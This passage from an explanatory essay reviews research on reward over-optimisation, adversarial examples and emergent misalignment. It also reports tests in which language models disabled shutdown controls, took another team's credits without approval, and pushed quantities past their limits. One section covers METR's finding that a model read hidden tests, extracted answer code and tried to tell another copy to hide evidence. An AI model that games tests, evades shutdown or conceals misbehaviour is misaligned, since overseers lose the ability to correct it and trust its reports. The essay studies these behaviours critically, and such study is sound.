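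Best-of-n also shows that a process can exploit a score even when the system producing the answers is not trained to raise it. The language model stays the same throughout and gets no feedback on which answer the researchers keep. The errors accumulate because the selection rule favours answers that the imitation scores too highly.

Larger reward models and more training data both improved the results, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Increasing the language model from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters did not make the over-optimisation worse. This is mildly reassuring, since in the simple-goal stories a more capable machine does more damage with the same flawed score. But the researchers tried only two sizes, and they did not think either model could deliberately manipulate the reward model. They warned that the curves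 might not hold for systems that could.

The experiment also bears on Hibbard's idea of a recogniser that keeps relearning from people. If developers stop k times to collect new ratings and retrain the reward model, the original's score after reinforcement learning should improve by

β × d × log k

assuming that α and β stay the same and the distances covered in each round add up. Fresh ratings should therefore delay the decline, as Hibbard hoped, as long as the people giving them can still recognise a good answer. The experiment couldn't test that condition, because it treated the original reward model's judgements as the truth. It leaves out cases such as the GPT-4o update, where people approved of answers that were bad for them.

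Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. With GPT-4 as the judge, it found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fit these results well. Long answers were one sign of over-optimisation, but correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

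*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeats the general design with a reward model of 70 billion parameters as the judge and imitations of 0.6 to 4 billion. It finds that performance grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the divergence that the developers allow. Once K is large enough, allowing more brings no further gain without more data. Data is also an expensive remedy. When it is the limiting factor, doubling performance means multiplying log M by four, which would take developers from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. This formula levels off where the 2022 curve turns down, so it gives some hope that careful optimisation can avoid the decline.

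### What a network scores highest

The molecular smiley face example depends on what a network would score highest, which may look nothing like its training examples. Researchers can investigate this with adversarial examples, which are inputs that look ordinary to people but that a network classifies wrongly. They make one by calculating how each pixel of an image affects the network's error, then changing every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error. The network may then be almost certain that a photograph of a bird shows something else, even though the photograph looks the same to a person.

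Zack Davis's *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) reviews this research and asks what it means for alignment. In one experiment, Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell apart points on two spheres with the same centre, of radius 1 and 1.3. After a million examples, it made no mistakes on 10 million new points. But its boundary was in the wrong place in most directions, so it had to misclassify some points on the spheres. A smile recogniser could likewise pass every practical test and still make errors that an optimiser could exploit.

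Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that some of these errors come from real patterns in the data. For example, they altered pictures of bicycles so that a network classified them as birds, then labelled them as birds. A second network trained only on such mislabelled pictures did well on ordinary photographs, so the patterns, though invisible to people, must have carried useful information about real birds and bicycles. The first network had learned to recognise birds successfully, but not in the way people do, which was Yudkowsky's worry about Hibbard's recogniser.

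Networks can also learn from adversarial examples. Aleksander Madry and colleagues repeatedly searched for small changes that would fool a network trained to read handwritten digits, and trained it to resist them. When they searched for changes large enough to fool the improved network, the search began to alter the digits in ways people would recognise, such as removing part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4.

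Guy Gaziv and colleagues similarly altered photographs to fool networks that had already had this kind of training. The changes were less than a quarter as large as the typical difference between two photographs. The networks had come close enough to human vision that the same changes also altered what people reported seeing when the images appeared for up to 0.8 seconds. Random changes of the same size had no effect on people's judgements.

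These results bear on a 2018 disagreement between Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky predicted that gradient descent, the standard method of training networks, would leave "weird squiggles" in what they learned, and that more computing power would not remove them. By squiggles he meant irregularities in the boundary of a concept, not the physical patterns that a squiggle maximiser makes. Christiano thought large enough networks with enough data could probably learn to resist adversarial examples. Davis takes Gaziv's experiment as a sign that Christiano may be right, but doesn't regard the problem as solved.

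A reader objected that this training might only patch the symptoms. Researchers must decide in advance what changes an adversary can make, and they must assume that a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. A superintelligence choosing among possible futures would not be limited to those changes, and nobody could supply correct labels for futures no one has imagined. Asking people about each future would be slow, and Gaziv's results suggest that people can be fooled too.

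Davis also discusses Katja Grace's observation that image generators produce convincing faces and don't leave out the nostrils. This counts against the fear that a learned concept will omit something essential. But an image generator produces a plausible face, whereas a maximiser would search for the image that scored highest as a face, and Davis warns that such a search could be unsafe.

### Told to keep a balance

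A language model may start pushing one quantity ever higher even when its instructions say to keep it within limits. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this with two small language models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. The models played simple text games of 100 steps, and each model played each game ten times. After every step, the game reported the current quantities and the rewards.

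In one game, the model had to keep a single quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up and down. Both models mostly succeeded. When they had to manage two independent quantities, they often began well and then drove one of them far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini repeatedly raised the amount it added to the second quantity by five units, until it was adding 325 units at a time. The quantity finished almost 11,000 above its target of 100.

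GPT-4o mini does not seem to have been maximising its score, even though its behaviour looks like a maximiser's. The game gave one point for each unit added and took away ten for each unit of excess once the quantity left its permitted range. On the second-last step, the model gained 325 points and lost nearly 110,000. It wasn't simply maximising the amount it added either. The published rules for this game set no upper limit, so a machine with that goal would have named an enormous number at once. GPT-4o mini instead raised the amount by five each time, which looks more like continuing a number pattern.

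In another game, the models chose how to divide up to ten units at each step between two growing totals. Each extra unit was worth less as its total grew, and imbalance between the totals lowered the score. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave all ten units to the first total from the eleventh step onwards and ended with totals of 1,076 and 154. The last ten units added about 0.9 points, while the penalty for imbalance subtracted 460. Giving them to the smaller total would have added about 6.3 points and reduced the penalty. A reminder about balance in the instructions improved performance but did not eliminate the failures.

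Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations. The models may imitate their own recent moves, fall back on maximising when uncertain, or have learned from training that concentrating on one objective usually works. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also gives no overall failure rates, and results from two small models may not apply to much stronger ones.

The tests show that a sensible, limited instruction doesn't guarantee limited behaviour. But Bostrom's machine keeps recounting its million paperclips because each count slightly improves its score, whereas these models kept adding while their scores collapsed.

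### Shortcuts and resistance to shutdown

The simple-goal stories also predict that capable systems will break rules when doing so helps them reach a goal. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten language models on ordinary office and computing tasks that offered both an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, the model had to preserve a training run that was about to be stopped to save money. It could save the run's progress and ask for an extension, or disable the shutdown controls. In another, it could cover a budget shortfall by taking credits from a different team without approval.

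Each of the seven tasks came in eight versions, and every model attempted each version three times. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 attempts, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases, and three of the tasks for 85 per cent. The rules allowed the shortcut in two of the eight versions, so the figure is not purely a rate of disobedience.

Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect. When the forbidden shortcut was the only way to finish a task, the rate at which the models took it rose by 15.7 percentage points, or about 33 more cases in 210 attempts. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. The models therefore responded to whether the shortcut was useful, as the argument about instrumental goals predicts. Even then, they usually obeyed the rule and failed the task. A machine that cared only about completing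 the task would have taken the shortcut if it saw it and expected it to work.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues label behaviour "instrumental" based on what a model did, without inferring why. A model that disables a shutdown control may be trying to finish its task, or it may have misjudged which action the rules covered. Their tasks were also short and low-stakes, so the results show little about what the same models would do with a real opportunity to gain power.

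Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, asked whether reinforcement learning makes such behaviour more common. They tested 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open language model, saved at different points in its training. The developers first trained it to imitate good answers, then to prefer better answers to worse ones, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The researchers gave each version the same 76 scenarios from InstrumentalEval, a test introduced in the 2025 paper *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*. GPT-4o judged whether the responses contained reasoning about, for example, avoiding shutdown, making copies or hiding unwanted behaviour.

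| Stage of training | Responses judged instrumental |
|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0% |
| After learning from preferences | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

Much of the early rise came before reinforcement learning began, and the final model gave fewer instrumental responses than the first one tested. Thirteen scenarios that had produced an instrumental response after the first stage no longer did, while three others produced one for the first time. The average score fell less sharply than the percentage of instrumental responses, from 0.30 to 0.22, because the percentage includes only scores of at least 0.5. In a larger model from the same family, the percentage also fell, from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent.

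The peak is the least reliable part of this result. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the same responses, it agreed with GPT-4o on 88 per cent of those from the final model but only 55 per cent of those from step 200. Two judges giving random yes-or-no answers would agree about half the time. Another limitation is that the test examines what models write about imaginary situations, and a model can describe a plan to avoid shutdown without having the goal of carrying it out.

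These results are evidence against the idea that all reinforcement learning steadily makes a model seek power. They are weaker evidence about training in which power would be useful. Extra computers or a way to avoid shutdown would not help OLMo solve a short mathematics problem, so its rewards did little to encourage seeking either.

### A score that depends on how cheating counts

Some models now cheat often enough to make their abilities hard to measure. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model can complete half the time. In June, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic software.

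METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a flaw in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's early submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests used to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR treats such attempts.

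| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of them robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all results for several of the long tasks that matter most, so the middle estimate's upper limit is equivalent to more than five years of full-time work.

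GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its task, like the cleaning robot that tapes a photograph over its camera, but this doesn't show that the model has high scores as a lasting goal. Training may have rewarded it for passing hidden tests and so strengthened any method that worked, including looking for the tests. METR thinks the wording of its tasks and prompts may also affect how often a model cheats. The evidence for a lasting goal would be stronger if a model looked for ways to raise its score when its task gave it no reason to, or if it gave up other things it normally pursues to protect that score.

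Concealment is more worrying than simple cheating. METR says that GPT-5.6 Sol concealed misbehaviour, and that the incidents OpenAI reported included attempts to tell another copy of the model to hide evidence. METR still finds it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI caught and reported behaviour that was fairly open. It would be more concerned if a later model seemed much better behaved, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Good behaviour would then be as hard to interpret as it is in the smiley-face story. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

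### Does training produce one simple goal?

In March 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope published a long list of objections to an interview in which Yudkowsky had predicted disaster. One concerned Yudkowsky's comparison between training and evolution. Evolution selected people for having descendants but produced people who want ice cream, so Yudkowsky expects training to produce similarly unintended goals. Pope replied that evolution only built a brain that learns from rewards, and that people came to like ice cream because they ate it and found it rewarding. Developers control the rewards more directly than evolution did, because they can choose what a system does in training and which of its actions they reinforce.

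If Pope is right, a system's aims should stay fairly close to what its training rewarded, and rewarding many kinds of behaviour should produce many aims. The agent that ran past the coin is only a partial counterexample, because pursuing the aim it learned had accompanied every reward in its training. Flattery and cheating on tests are also close to what developers reward. None of these systems learned a goal as far from its training as squiggles would be.

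Someone who expects squiggles can reply that these systems are too weak to settle the matter. Ngo's argument and Soares's criticism of the diamond plan concern a later stage, when a machine reflects on its mixture of aims and tries to make them consistent. Pope's objection is a reason to think training is less likely to produce an arbitrary goal directly, but it doesn't rule out the machine's goals changing at that later stage.

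A more recent line of research asks why training on a small amount of bad behaviour can change a model so widely. In what researchers call emergent misalignment, they train a language model on harmful answers in one narrow area and it begins to give sinister answers about unrelated subjects. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, note that experts surveyed in advance failed to predict this. (This is Edward Turner, not the Alex Turner who wrote about reward.)

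Soligo and colleagues found that a model can learn to misbehave only in the narrow area it is trained on, but only if training includes an extra penalty to keep the change from spreading. The general solution, in which the model misbehaves in other areas too, fits the training data better, holds up better when the network is disturbed, and has more effect on how the model handles the kind of text it originally learned from. Separate training runs also produced the same internal representation of general misalignment, which researchers could use to detect or reduce the behaviour.

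This supports one part of Ngo's argument about simple goals. Training produced a broader pattern than the narrow behaviour in the examples, and that pattern was more efficient to represent. But a model that gives stereotypically evil answers on many subjects has not acquired a single simple goal. A villain in a novel may want money, revenge and admiration, and he doesn't judge every possible future only by how many copies of one object it contains.

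The study gives another reason to doubt that training would produce a desire for squiggles. General misalignment was easy to learn partly because it already mattered in the model's original training text, which is full of human ideas about villains. A desire for some meaningless molecular pattern would not have that advantage. A broad tendency to be helpful might, but these experiments trained models on harmful examples and do not show that good behaviour spreads as easily.

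Later findings differ on how stable the effect is. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different training schedules to find versions of a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong examples, which supports the claim that the general solution is hard to avoid. But the misalignment was uneven across questions, and the model's internal activity before the harmful training helped predict which ones it would later answer badly. The outcome therefore depended on the model's state before that training as well as on the new examples.

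*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is much more fragile than earlier studies implied. Most of the apparent recovery, which at first seemed to take only a few good examples, came from a difference in the length of the training answers. When the researchers corrected for length, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again over repeated cycles. A model that protected a lasting goal should be harder to switch back and forth.

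Researchers also dispute how to measure misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the same answers can receive quite different misalignment scores when researchers change the judge or the threshold. It proposes measuring eight kinds of bad behaviour separately and checking whether the model has also become less capable, because a single score can't show whether a model has acquired a harmful aim or become worse at answering questions.
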